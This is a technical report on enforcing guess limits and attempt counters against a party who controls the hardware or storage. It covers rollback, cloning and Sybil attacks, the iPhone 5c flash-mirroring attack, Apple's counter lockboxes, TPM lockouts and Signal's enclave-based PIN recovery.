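# Where to Enforce Rate Limits and Attempt Counters When the Limited Party Can Reach Them

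## What a limit needs in order to hold

A rate limit caps how many actions a person or program may take in a given period, and an attempt counter caps the total. Phones and websites use these limits to stop people from guessing passcodes and passwords, and companies that sell computing by the request use them to hold customers to a quota. All of these limits depend on a stored number, and they can fail when the person under the limit can tamper with it.

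For example, a program on a laptop might hold the key to an encrypted diary and release it to anyone who types the right four-digit PIN. After each wrong PIN, the program adds one to a number in a file, and it refuses further guesses once the number reaches 3. The laptop's user copies the file while the number is still 0, makes three wrong guesses, then restores the copy and guesses three more times. By repeating this, the user can try all 10,000 PINs, even though the program has no bug in the ordinary sense.

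The user here is the *limited party*, the person, program or organisation whose actions the limit restricts. The number in the file is the *counter*. The *enforcement point* is the component that reads the counter and allows or refuses the next action, here a few lines of the program. The diary's key is the *gated resource*, the thing the limit protects. The diary program counts every guess in the same file. A website has many visitors, so it must count guesses by account, device, network address or payment card, and the identifier it uses is the *limit key*. A *lockout* is the refusal of further attempts once the limit is reached, and it may last a minute or be permanent.

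### How limits fail

The user performed a *rollback* on the file, which means restoring an earlier copy of stored state so that used attempts become available again. A real example is the rollback of the iPhone 5c's passcode counter. Hiding the count from the user does not prevent a rollback. *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) presents nearly the same program, with a limit of ten guesses, running inside an *enclave*, a region of a processor that isolates a program and its memory from the machine's operator. The operator cannot see the PIN or change the count in memory. But the count has to survive a restart, so the program writes it to disk, which the operator controls. He crashes the machine, restores the disk to a state from before the last increment, and starts the program again. Encrypting or signing the file makes no difference, because the old copy was genuine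 when the program wrote it and still passes every check. After the restart, the program cannot distinguish this attack from an ordinary crash.

A user can edit the file to change the count from 3 to 0, or delete it so that the program creates a new one. Signing the file with a key that the user cannot read stops direct edits, so discussions of well-built systems spend much more time on rollback, in which the user restores an earlier copy.

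An attacker may also be able to bypass the counter without changing it. Camenisch, Lehmann and colleagues describe the usual case for websites, in which a thief who has copied the data a server uses to verify passwords can test guesses on his own computer, where no server counts them. Their Memento protocol spreads that data over several servers so that no server can verify a guess alone. The thief must then break into more than a set number of them at once or submit his guesses online, where the honest servers can throttle him.

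The limit also depends on saving the new count before checking the PIN. The program that Chu and colleagues print reads the count, adds one, refuses if the result exceeds ten, writes the new count, forces it onto the disk, and only then compares the PIN. The forcing step matters because operating systems often hold recent writes in memory for a while. Without it, an attacker could learn whether a guess was right and crash the machine before the new count reached the disk. Protection against rollback would not help, because nobody would have restored an earlier count.

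The standard defence against rollback is a *monotonic counter*, whose value can only increase. *CRISP* (2024) lists several places where hardware makers have provided such counters, including some Intel processors, the security chip known as a Trusted Platform Module, and a protected area of certain flash memory. *Memoir*, by Parno, Lorch and colleagues, describes how programs use one. Each time the program saves its state, it increments the hardware counter and writes the new value into the saved file. On restart, it compares the two values. If the file carries the value 4 and the hardware reads 7, the file is old and the program rejects it.

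That still leaves *cloning*, which means running several copies of the counting component so that each grants its own allowance. *No Forking Way* (Briongos, Soriente and colleagues, 2023) describes how an operator starts two copies of an enclave from the same saved state and feeds them different inputs, so that each advances independently. With the diary program, one copy would take guesses 0000 to 0002 and the other 0003 to 0005, both counting from zero. The copies have to run at the same time, because if the second starts after the first has saved its new count, it loads that count and the attack fails.

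Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, examined 72 proposals for software built on Intel's enclaves and judged 14 of them vulnerable to cloning, including three that used monotonic counters to prevent rollback. These counts don't measure how often guess limits fail, because nine of the 14 are databases, where the harm is mostly that two customers see different contents, and only one of the five key and password managers in the sample was judged vulnerable. One program prevented cloning by reserving every monotonic counter on the machine when it started, so that a second copy could not get one, but this also left none for any other program.

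The limited party can also get around a working counter by using many identities. If a service allows three guesses per account and accounts are free, a hundred accounts give three hundred guesses. Customers of AI companies do the same when they open many accounts to escape a quota. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (2023) cites a result by John Douceur that only some form of trusted certification can rule out such attacks, and adds that Douceur gave no specific method. A limit key therefore restrains people only to the extent that somebody makes new keys hard to get.

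Limits that involve waiting also need a clock that the user can't change. If a program imposes an hour's delay after three wrong PINs but reads the time from the user's laptop, the user can skip the delay by setting the clock forward. Chu and colleagues give reliance on the host's time as an example of a fault that their rollback protection would not fix. Parno and colleagues suggest that a program that needs the time should take it as an input signed by a trusted source.

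### The arithmetic of repeated tries

If a secret is equally likely to be any of K values and the limited party makes q different guesses, the chance that one of them is right is q/K. For three guesses at a four-digit PIN, that is 3 in 10,000.

A reset gives back all q guesses, and the guesser remembers which values have failed, so after R resets he has tried (R+1)q different values. His chance of success is then (R+1)q/K, up to a maximum of 1. For the diary program, 3,333 resets make success certain, and a script can easily do that many, though it would be tedious by hand. Each clone or extra account also adds q guesses, provided it lets him guess at the same secret. If some PINs are more popular than others, a guesser who tries those first does better than the formula, so q/K is his minimum chance if he guesses sensibly.

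Other attempts do not use up a list. A trick that works one time in a hundred may fail today and work tomorrow, and today's failure rules nothing out. If each try succeeds with chance p, independently of the rest, then all n tries fail with chance (1−p)^n, and at least one succeeds with chance

1 − (1−p)^n.

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 3% in three tries, 63% in a hundred, and 95% in three hundred, so a limit of a hundred gives little protection. These figures assume that the tries are independent. If they tend to fail together for some shared reason, the chance of success within a hundred tries is below 63%.

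A rate limit with no cap on total guesses changes only how long the guesser waits. At one guess an hour, trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs takes nearly fourteen months. At ten guesses a minute, it takes under seventeen hours. Whether either delay is enough depends on how long the secret remains valuable.

### The reference monitor, applied to a counter

The general problem is much older than enclaves. In 1972 a panel advising the US Air Force concluded that the military had been defending its computers against the wrong people. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine, but the panel worried about what it called the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who could write and run programs on the same computer as the security controls. The limited party in this report's cases is in nearly the same position.

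*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every reference by any program to any data, program or device against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism that does the checking has to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Applied to a counter, "always invoked" means that every route to the gated resource goes through the count. A second login page with no limit breaks this requirement, and so does a stray copy of the encrypted diary if its key is derived from the PIN. "Tamper-proof" applies to the stored number as well as the code that reads it, and it means that the limited party can't edit the number, restore an earlier value, or duplicate it. Anderson also requires the mechanism to be small, because unless someone can examine all of it, nobody has grounds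 for believing that the other two requirements hold.

Anderson applied the test to a Honeywell computer of the day. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But to read or write files, the program called on the operating system, most of which ran with the confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system is instead counted as the checking mechanism, that mechanism comes to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Teams that set out to break into the system succeeded. A counter inside a large application is open to the same objection.

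Anderson also stated that the idea assumes reliable identification of every user and physical protection of the equipment. It therefore does not help against a limited party who uses many identities, and it helps little against one who has the hardware at home.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* turned this kind of thinking into a list of design principles, two of which apply directly to counters. *Complete mediation* requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. The diary program fails during recovery. The principle also requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request, which for a counter means a sound limit key. Saltzer and Schroeder also warn designers against reusing the result of an earlier check. If a server reads a count of 2 and then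 handles twenty simultaneous guesses based on that reading, it allows twenty guesses when it meant to allow one, so it has to read and raise the count in a single step.

The same paper describes the protected subsystem, a set of procedures whose data nothing else can reach directly. For a counter, this suggests an interface that lets the limited party request an attempt but not set the count. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that some of the paper's principles had become staples of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation "have failed to thrive".

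*Fail-safe defaults* means that a system should refuse unless it finds a reason to permit. If the counter is missing, unreadable or older than it should be, the enforcement point should refuse the attempt. A program that creates a counter reading 0 when it finds no counter file permits by default instead. Strackx and Piessens state in *Ariadne* that an enclave program restarting after a crash must either recover its last stored state or, if it detects tampering with that state, stop.

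A program that stops when its counter and saved file disagree can also lock out honest users. Parno and colleagues point out that a computer may crash just after the program has raised its monotonic counter and just before it has saved the matching file. If the counter is then at 8 and the newest file is numbered 7, the program will reject every file from then on. It can't safely accept a file that is one step behind, because an attacker could then crash the machine after each guess and enter a different one. Their system, Memoir, keeps a short summary of all past requests in protected memory and, after a crash, accepts only the request that was in progress. Since the program is deterministic, repeating the same guess produces the same answer, and the attacker learns nothing new.

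They also considered a scheme in which the program computes its answer, hands it over in encrypted form, and reveals it only after the new state is safely stored. They rejected it partly because an attacker might infer the answer from the time taken or the size of the output. He could then decline to store the new state after each wrong guess, and so make unlimited wrong guesses.

Strict lockouts cause a different problem even when no machine crashes, because anyone who can submit wrong passwords for an account can lock its owner out. *Account Lockouts*, a study of this kind of attack, finds that adding a second form of authentication does not stop it, because the flaw is in the lockout policy itself. Backups are also a problem, because an administrator who restores last night's disk after a failure also restores last night's counters, even with no bad intent. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and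 colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, therefore argue against blocking every rollback. They built a reference monitor that permits the rollbacks a policy authorises and records them in a log that shows any tampering. Such a policy is useful for a counter only if somebody other than the limited party writes it.

### Why software cannot count its own runs

No change to the diary program would make its limit hold on a laptop that the user fully controls. The program's code, files and working memory are all data that the user can save, for instance by running the program in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and taking a snapshot. When the user restores the snapshot, any record of what the program has done since then disappears. Hiding copies of the counter around the disk doesn't help, because restoring the snapshot resets them too.

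*One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) starts from the fact that software alone cannot limit how many times it is run, since anyone can copy it and run it again. The paper examines how little hardware would be enough to make a one-time program, which its holder can run on a single input of his choice, learning the output for that input and nothing more about the program. The idea extends to programs that run at most k times.

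One proposed solution is a device called a one-time memory, which holds two secret keys and a tamper-proof bit, initially 0. The holder sends it a 0 or a 1 to choose a key. If the tamper-proof bit is still 0, the device sets it to 1 and then returns that key. After that it returns only an error, so the other key can never be retrieved.

To turn a program into a one-time program, its author first rewrites it as a circuit of simple logic gates and creates two random keys for each input bit, one for 0 and one for 1. The author then encrypts the gates so that the circuit runs only with one key per input bit, and puts each pair of keys in its own one-time memory. A four-digit PIN fits in 14 bits, so the diary would need 14 memories per guess, or 42 for three tries. The user can copy the encrypted circuit any number of times, but every copy needs keys, and he has only the keys for the PIN he has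 already tried.

Goldwasser and colleagues knew that a shielded processor could also do the job by running the whole program and keeping a counter inside. They preferred the memory because people can scrutinise a simple device more thoroughly, and because a device that computes tends to leak information about the data it handles, such as through its power use. A one-time memory never reads the key that the holder did not choose, so its operation does not leak that key. The design still assumes that the bit is tamper-proof and that memory the device never touches stays secret. These assumptions are relatively modest, but they depend on physical hardware, and mathematics cannot guarantee them. Matthew Green (2022), in a blog post also titled *One-Time Programs*, wrote that to his knowledge nobody had ever built the tokens.

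Others have looked for substitutes. *One-Time Programs made Practical* (Zhao et al., 2019) uses enclaves, either to enforce the single run directly or to serve as the one-time memory. *One Time Programs with Limited Memory* (Durnoga et al., 2015) needs no special hardware, but it assumes limits on how much data can leak from the device and how much memory the device has. Neither assumption holds for a laptop whose owner can copy the whole disk to a bigger machine, so the result narrows the 2008 claim but doesn't make the diary program secure.

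The alternative is to involve another party in every run. Green notes that restoring a snapshot gains the user nothing if each run needs a message from the program's author, who can keep the count on his own machine. Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) apply a version of this to enclaves in *ROTE*. They argue that a single machine cannot efficiently prevent rollback, but that several processors can assist one another. According to Parno and colleagues, the standard for Trusted Platform Modules required a monotonic counter to sustain only one increment every five seconds, and the chip's protected memory would wear out in less than 28 hours at one write a second. Those limits would not affect a person typing PINs, but they would be unworkable for a service that meters thousands of requests a second.

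### Counts and costs

Some defences make each guess take more computing time or memory instead of counting guesses. A website normally stores a scrambled form of each password, called a hash, and checks a login by hashing what the visitor typed and comparing the results. Brekalo, Strackx and Piessens (2016), in *Mitigating Password Database Breaches*, list two ways to make hashing more demanding: PBKDF2, which slows it down, and scrypt, which makes it need more memory. Proof of work applies the same idea to network requests by making the caller first solve a small puzzle that takes some computing to solve and very little to check.

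None of this sets a maximum number of guesses. If each guess takes c units of computing and the guesser has B units, he can make B/c guesses, and his chance of finding one of K equally likely secrets is B/(cK), up to 1. Making each guess slower therefore multiplies the strength a secret already has, which is almost none for a short PIN. If scrambling each guess takes a full second, one computer can still try every four-digit PIN in less than two hours and fifty minutes, and ten computers can do it in about seventeen minutes. Eight random letters have about 209 billion possibilities, so at the same speed one computer would need some 6,600 years, and a thousand computers would need under seven.

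Saltzer and Schroeder called this the work factor. There are 456,976 four-letter passwords, which might be enough to stop someone typing each guess at a terminal, but a machine that tests a million a second can try them all in under half a second.

Making each guess take more computation limits guessing without a stored count, so the guesser has nothing to restore, edit or duplicate. Slow hashing, for example, keeps working after a thief has copied the password data, when a count on the server no longer matters. The drawback is that the defender must also run the slow hash for every honest login. Brekalo and colleagues describe the difficulty as weakening the attacker "without putting strain on the defender". They also list a third approach, which stores part of the password secret in separate hardware. A thief who has only the database then needs that hardware for every guess, so its owner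 can put a counter there.

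## The iPhone passcode counter, from the 5c to the current design

The iPhone also makes every guess depend on a piece of hardware, but this hardware is inside the phone. The limited party is anyone who has the phone but doesn't know its passcode, such as a thief or a police examiner. They can open the phone, remove its chips, cut its power and restart it as often as they like. The gated resource is the set of keys that decrypt the owner's files. Each phone keeps one count of wrong passcodes, so the limit key is the phone itself, and extra accounts don't allow more guesses.

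### Why the guessing has to happen on the phone

An iPhone combines the user's passcode with a unique ID (UID), a random key that the factory fuses into the main processor. The result unlocks a small set of keys, which in turn unlock the phone's files. *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* (Skorobogatov, 2016) reports that software running on the phone cannot read the UID, so nobody can test passcodes without the original processor.

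If the encryption key depended only on the passcode, an examiner could copy the phone's encrypted memory to a fast computer and try every four-digit code there. Because it also depends on the UID, the examiner would have to guess that long random value too. Draschbacher's (2026) university lecture *iOS Platform Security* explains that because guesses have to run on the device, the device can impose delays and a maximum number of attempts. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* states that since the A9 chip each processor has generated its own UID during manufacture, and that neither Apple nor its suppliers can obtain it.

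Encrypted backups on a computer lack this protection. Apple (2026) says in its platform security guide that the backup password goes through 10 million rounds of slow hashing, but concedes that an attacker could still spread the guessing over many computers because the backup isn't tied to one device.

The iPhone also slows down guessing by making each attempt take about 80 milliseconds, according to Apple's *Passcodes and passwords*. At that speed, trying every six-character code of lowercase letters and digits would take more than five and a half years. Trying every four-digit code would take only about 13 minutes, and every six-digit code about 22 hours, so a short numeric passcode depends almost entirely on the counter for protection.

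### Resetting the count on an iPhone 5c

The iPhone 5c had its UID in the processor but its retry count in a different chip. *iPhone 5c NAND mirroring attack*, by Skorobogatov and Kuhn, explains that the phone stored everything that had to survive a power-off in one flash memory chip on the main board. (NAND is the type of flash memory, and mirroring means making an exact copy.) The phone made the user wait about five seconds after the fifth wrong code, one minute after the sixth, and eventually an hour. The owner could also set it to delete all data after ten wrong codes.

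In February 2016 the FBI announced that it could not unlock a 5c recovered from a suspect in the San Bernardino attack. It asked Apple for a version of the operating system without the limits, and when Apple refused, it obtained a court order. Several technical experts suggested copying the flash chip, making some guesses, then restoring the old contents, which would not require Apple's help. The FBI's director, James Comey, told reporters on 24 March that the FBI would not use this method, saying "It doesn't work". Later that month the Justice Department dropped its demand and said it had accessed the data.

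Sergei Skorobogatov, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, tried the method on second-hand phones from eBay. Apple had glued the chip down as well as soldering it, so he had to work a thin blade under it while heating it with air at 330°C. He then wired the chip to a connector so that he could plug it in and out. The longer wires distorted the signals, and the phone kept crashing until he added small resistors. The chip used undocumented commands, which he worked out by recording its traffic with the processor. After that he could copy the whole memory in about 80 minutes.

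In the attack, Skorobogatov started the phone, which took about 35 seconds, and entered six passcodes. He then shut the phone down, moved the chip to a test board, and used a laptop to restore the parts of the memory that had changed. This restored the original count, so he could put the chip back and enter six more codes. Each cycle took 90 seconds on average, so trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take about 40 hours.

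Flash memory wears out with rewriting, which limits this version of the attack. A four-digit passcode needs at most 1,667 restores, and such chips can take a few thousand rewrites, though nobody knows how many a used phone's chip has already had. A six-digit passcode would need more than 160,000 restores, which would very likely destroy the chip.

Using several copies of the chip avoids that problem. Skorobogatov's first copy would not start the phone, because the original contained hidden areas that ordinary read commands did not reach. Once he had found and copied those as well, the duplicate worked. An attacker can prepare many duplicates and restore some while he is guessing with another, which cuts the cycle to 45 seconds. For four digits the maximum time is then

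(10,000/6) × 45 = 75,000 seconds,

or just under 21 hours. For six digits it is about three months. Skorobogatov calls this cloning, but he duplicated only the memory. Every guess still went through the one processor with the right UID, so the copies could not take guesses at the same time. In this report's terms it is still a rollback, with less waiting.

The parts cost less than 100 dollars. The total times are projected from the length of one cycle, but the experiment showed that restoring the memory restores the guesses, so Comey was wrong about this model. It doesn't settle whether the FBI should have tried it in March 2016, because removing the chip can damage both the chip and the board, and the investigators had only one phone.

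Skorobogatov and Kuhn expected that a device imitating the flash chip, together with automatic passcode entry, would cut the times to about 10 hours for four-digit passcodes and less than two months for six-digit ones. The iPhone 7 they examined had a faster and more complicated connection to the memory, which would have required special equipment to study. Skorobogatov proposed that the phone authenticate its memory in a way that prevents the replay of old contents, and advised users to choose passcodes of at least six digits.

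### Apple's counter lockbox

Since the iPhone 5s, Apple's phones have had a Secure Enclave, a separate processor within the main chip that handles encryption keys. Older versions keep their protected data in a small memory chip wired only to the Enclave. Apple acknowledges that this chip has no dedicated security features and that only the wiring keeps others out. Starting with the A12 processor, Apple replaced the memory chip with the Secure Storage Component, which has its own secret key, random number generator and physical tamper detection.

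Devices first released in autumn 2020 or later, including the iPhone 12, have a second version of this component, which adds *counter lockboxes*. Each lockbox stores a random 128-bit number called a salt, a 128-bit value for checking the passcode, an 8-bit counter, and an 8-bit maximum number of attempts.

The phone creates a lockbox as follows:

1. The Secure Enclave derives a value from the user's passcode and the UID, and sends it to the Storage Component together with the maximum number of attempts.
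2. The Storage Component generates the salt. From the salt, its own secret key and the value it has received, it computes two further values, a passcode verifier and the *lockbox entropy*.
3. It stores the verifier, the salt, the maximum and a count of 0, and returns the lockbox entropy to the Enclave. The keys to the user's files depend on this last value.

When someone later enters a passcode, the same two chips do the following:

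1. The Enclave derives a value from the entered code and the UID and sends it to the Storage Component.
2. The Storage Component adds one to the counter.
3. If the count now exceeds the maximum, the component erases the whole lockbox.
4. Otherwise it repeats the original computation and compares the resulting verifier with the stored one.
5. If they match, it returns the lockbox entropy and sets the counter back to 0. If they don't match, the count stays at its new value.

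The counter can therefore go down only when someone enters the right passcode.

Early smart cards show why the count goes up before the check. Some of them compared the PIN first and recorded a failure only if the PIN was wrong. Recording the failure meant writing to permanent memory, which took a few milliseconds and drew extra current. A smart card gets its power from the reader, so a thief who built his own reader could watch the current while he guessed. If the current rose, he knew the PIN was wrong and cut the power before the card could finish recording the failure. The card then restarted with its old count, and he could try the next PIN.

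Raising the count before checking the guess defeats this attack. If the thief cuts the power after the count goes up, he has used an attempt, and if he cuts it earlier, the card never checks his guess. An owner whose battery dies between those steps also loses an attempt, but gets it back the next time he enters the right code.

The order of these steps would not have protected the iPhone 5c, because Skorobogatov could restore the count whenever he liked. The lockbox prevents this by keeping the count inside the Storage Component, along with the secret needed to produce the lockbox entropy. On the 5c, only the phone's software connected the count to the key, so the FBI could ask for altered software, and Skorobogatov needed only to change the stored number.

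With a lockbox, an attacker who controlled the operating system, or even the Secure Enclave, could skip the delays between guesses but would still need the Storage Component to test each passcode, and it increments the counter every time. Creating a new lockbox would not help, because its different salt would produce different entropy, and the owner's files depend on the old value. The attacker can't query the Storage Component from another device either, because it communicates with its paired Enclave over an encrypted and authenticated connection, and the value it checks depends on that phone's UID.

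Keeping everything in one chip also avoids the crash problem that Memoir (Parno et al.) solves, because the lockbox has no separate file that must agree with the count.

### What ten guesses are worth

A thief who gets ten guesses has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a random four-digit passcode and a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a random six-digit one.

A thief does much better against codes that people choose than against random ones, because many people choose the same codes. In 2011 the app developer Daniel Amitay counted 204,508 four-digit codes that users had set in one of his iPhone apps, and the ten most popular made up about 15% of them. If phone passcodes follow the same pattern, a thief who tried those ten codes on each of a hundred stolen phones could expect to open about fifteen. If the codes were random, he would have a 10% chance of opening even one. Amitay's users may have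 chosen their codes with less care than they would for a phone, since the codes protected only an app. Six-digit codes have a hundred times as many possibilities, but they add less protection than that when people choose 123456 or a date. A thief who knows the owner can also try family birthdays first.

Entering all ten guesses by hand takes at least 12 hours and 21 minutes. Apple imposes no delay after the first three wrong codes, then delays of 1 minute, 5 minutes, 15 minutes, 1 hour, 3 hours and 8 hours after the fourth through ninth. The Secure Enclave enforces these delays, and restarting the phone during one only starts that delay over.

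### The lockout in a PC's security chip

Personal computers use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) for a similar job. Windows can be set to ask for a PIN at start-up, which the TPM checks before it releases the disk key. The TPM keeps a single count of failures for all the secrets it protects in this way, so wrong guesses at one can lock the others too.

Windows sets a TPM 2.0, the current standard, to lock after 32 failures and to subtract one failure for every ten minutes the computer stays on. A guesser gets 32 quick tries and then one every ten minutes, or 144 a day. Trying every four-digit PIN at that rate would take about 69 days, and trying every six-digit PIN would take about 19 years. Apple's limit allows only ten tries however long the guesser waits, but the PC's owner can never lose data to a lockout and only has to wait.

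The TPM standard handles power cuts differently from the lockbox. If the computer loses power without shutting down properly after someone has tried a protected secret, the TPM adds a failure to the count at the next start. The guesser can't tell in advance whether his guess is right, so he gains nothing by cutting the power on every attempt.

In many PCs the TPM is firmware, a program running on a small security processor inside the main one, rather than a separate chip. *faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on AMD's version. The researchers briefly disturbed the processor's supply voltage as it started, which made it accept their code, and then extracted the secret that encrypts the TPM's stored data. This let them decrypt the data and read the keys without submitting a PIN to the TPM. An attacker needs the computer for two to three hours.

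The attack completely opened disks that BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, protected with the TPM alone. If BitLocker also required a PIN, the attacker still had to guess it, but he could do so on his own computers with no lockout, so the protection depended on how complex the PIN was. Jacob and colleagues concluded that once an attacker has broken the TPM, a TPM with a PIN protects a disk less well than a reasonable passphrase without a TPM.

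Skorobogatov never extracted the 5c's fused key, so he had to keep using the original processor and resetting the count. The attack on AMD's firmware extracted the equivalent secret, after which the count no longer mattered. In principle, someone who extracted the UID and the contents of Apple's Storage Component, including its secret key, could also test passcodes on another computer and ignore the counter.

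### What forensic tools achieve against current phones

Police forces buy tools that extract data from locked phones, including Cellebrite's products and Magnet Forensics' GrayKey. These companies keep their methods secret, so the public evidence is mostly leaks, advertising and statements from other companies in the business.

The clearest statement about guessing comes from ElcomSoft, which sells forensic software. Its employee Oleg Afonin wrote in *The Evolution of iOS Passcode Security* (2025) that there was no known way to brute-force passcodes on the iPhone 12 or later, and that the new generation of the Secure Enclave was the likely reason. A company that sells such tools has little reason to exaggerate how hard the job is. But Afonin could only report on known methods, and a competitor might have a secret one.

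For older phones, Afonin cites a test, reported on LinkedIn, in which a tool tried 595,000 passcodes on a 2020 iPhone SE in 192 days, or about two a minute. The ten-attempt limit had clearly failed on that phone. Apple released this model before autumn 2020, so it has the first version of the Storage Component, which lacks lockboxes, though some later devices with the same A13 processor have them. The slow rate still gave some protection, since trying all the six-digit codes would take nearly eleven months.

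Leaked documents about GrayKey show a change between the same generations of phone. 404 Media's *Leaked Documents Show What Phones Secretive Tech 'Graykey' Can Unlock* reported in 2024 that the tool could get only partial data from modern iPhones running iOS 18 or 18.0.1. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *New leaks on police phone unlocking tech* adds that this limit applied to the iPhone 12 and newer, while the iPhone 11 was apparently open to full extraction. That would fit the lockbox being the obstacle, but the iPhone 12 also had a new main processor, so the documents can't show that the lockbox made the difference. They also don't define "partial", which may mean little more than information about the files, without their contents.

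More recent leaks concern phones that the owner has unlocked at least once since switching them on. After that first unlock, the phone keeps the keys to much of its data in memory, even when the screen is locked, so that apps can keep working in the background. Apple makes this the default for third-party apps' data. An attacker who finds a suitable software flaw can reach this data without guessing the passcode.

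To limit this, Apple added an automatic restart in iOS 18.1. A phone that stays locked for long enough, 72 hours according to Magnet Forensics, restarts and clears those keys from memory. An attacker then needs the passcode to recover the keys, and the counter limits how many guesses they can make.

In October 2026, *Possible new Cellebrite iPhone Radio Zero-Day* (Schneier, 2026) relayed a report about a leaked Cellebrite document describing Advanced Unlocks, which works on phones after the first unlock and uses a dedicated appliance with a stated range of about eight metres. The same month, *Entries Tagged "iPhone"* (Schneier, 2026) described a leaked training video for GrayKey Preserve, a device that prevents the automatic restart. That claim doesn't rest on the leak alone, because Magnet Forensics makes a similar one publicly in *Preserving your iOS extractions with Magnet Graykey and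 Graykey Preserve*. All of these accounts come from the companies, and this report cites no independent test of them. Neither product, as described, guesses passcodes, so even if the accounts are accurate, they are not evidence that anyone has defeated the lockbox.

Cellebrite (2026) also advertises access to the iPhone 17 and iOS 26, but in this industry "access" could mean anything from copying some data off an unlocked phone to finding its passcode.

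In January 2026, the FBI searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, and took her devices. Schneier quotes a court record in which the government said its examiners could not extract data from her iPhone because it was in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that turns off some features to give attackers fewer ways in. A statement to a court is more reliable than an advertisement, but it concerns a single phone, and the FBI might have succeeded later by another method. The government also credited Lockdown Mode, so the case is weak evidence of how well the passcode counter works.

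### When the owner forgets

The limit that stops a thief can also destroy the owner's data. With the Erase Data option on, ten consecutive wrong codes erase the phone. Afonin explains that newer phones do this by deleting the encryption keys. The encrypted files may remain in the flash memory, but nobody can read them, and the owner loses whatever he hasn't backed up.

With Erase Data turned off, according to Apple, the phone becomes disabled after ten attempts and has to be connected to a computer. On some older models, up to the iPhone 7 with iOS 12 or earlier, examiners could still find the passcode at that stage and recover the data. This may not be possible on newer phones, because Apple says the lockbox's Storage Component erases the protected data whenever attempts exceed the limit, and it mentions no exception for phones with Erase Data turned off. Some companies claim their tools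 can get around a forgotten passcode, but according to Afonin the tools they sell only reset the phone, which deletes the data and which the owner could do for free.

Apple has made accidental erasure less likely in several ways. Repeating a wrong code doesn't count as a new attempt, which helps an owner who keeps retyping an old passcode and gives a thief no new information. Apple has also lengthened the delays. Under the schedule that Afonin found in use until at least August 2023, a child playing with a phone could disable it in about two and a half hours, and now it takes more than twelve. Since iOS 17, an owner who has just changed his passcode and forgotten the new one can use the old one for a limited time.

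On Macs, the limit doesn't apply while the user is logged in, because malicious software could otherwise destroy the data by using up the attempts. A Mac owner who runs out of attempts at the login window gets ten more after restarting into recovery mode, and further attempts with any recovery methods they have set up.

A higher limit would help forgetful owners and add little risk for those with random passcodes. A thief with a hundred guesses at a random six-digit passcode would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. But Apple has to set one limit for everybody, including the people who chose 1234, for whom even ten guesses is too many.

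## Signal's PIN limit, where the server operator is the limited party

Signal, a messaging app, keeps encrypted copies of users' account settings, contact lists and group memberships on its servers, so that users can restore them on a new phone by typing a PIN. The PIN gives access to the decryption key, which is the gated resource. The counter for PIN guesses can't be kept on the old phone, because a user who has lost that phone must still be able to restore the data. Signal wants only the user to be able to read this data, so the limit on guesses has to bind Signal's own staff as well as thieves.

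A bank can count wrong PINs on its own computers because the people it wants to limit are outside the bank. An ordinary counter on Signal's servers would not limit Signal's administrators, who could change the count, or copy the encrypted data and test PINs on a machine that has no counter. Matthew Green estimates in *A few thoughts about Signal's Secure Value Recovery* (2020) that trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs this way would take seconds or minutes. Slow password hashing would help only a little with so few possible PINs.

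*Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes Signal's most elaborate design and the attackers it has to limit. A malicious Signal employee can start and stop machines and change their software. A cloud company that hosts the machines can also tamper with the hardware. An outside hacker may break in anywhere.

The PIN limit applies to each user account separately. Before anyone can try a PIN, Signal's authentication server checks that they control the account, for instance by sending a code to the phone number. This stops strangers from using up a user's guesses. It doesn't stop Signal, which runs the authentication server and could authenticate as any user. Signal could also deliberately use up a user's guesses, destroying their backup, and the design doesn't try to prevent that.

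### Why the count can't go on a disk

Joshua Lund (2019), in *Technology Preview for Secure Value Recovery*, describes Signal's first version, now known as SVR1. The phone puts the PIN through a slow hash and derives two values from the result, which Lund calls auth_key and c1. It also generates a random 256-bit number, c2. The master key, from which the app derives its other keys, depends on both c1 and c2:

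master_key = HMAC(c1, c2)

HMAC is a standard way of combining a key with other data. A user who remembers the PIN can recompute auth_key and c1 on any phone, but nobody can work out c2 from the PIN. The phone therefore sends auth_key and c2 to an enclave on Signal's servers. The enclave returns c2 only to a phone that submits the right auth_key, and it counts failed attempts. The limit also applies to Signal, so if the maximum is five, Signal gets only five guesses.

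The enclaves use Intel's SGX. Before sending anything, the phone performs *remote attestation*, in which the server's processor sends it a signed statement identifying the program the enclave is running. If Signal removed the limit from the program, the statement would change and the app would disconnect.

The enclave needs a safe place to keep the count. If it kept the count in an encrypted table on disk, Lund explains, an attacker could copy the disk, use up the guesses, and restore the copy to reset the count, as Skorobogatov did with the iPhone 5c's memory chip.

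A monotonic counter would reveal that the restored table was old. Intel once offered SGX programs such a counter on its desktop and laptop platforms, using a component outside the main processor, but later dropped it from its SGX development kit for Linux, which most servers run. Connell and colleagues looked for a substitute and report that an SGX program can't write to the TPM's registers from inside the enclave, and that TPMs limit how fast a counter can rise. The processor's registers don't help either, because the processor copies them to memory whenever it interrupts the enclave, and an attacker can roll back that copy. After consulting Intel, Connell and colleagues knew of no efficient secure counter for newer enclaves.

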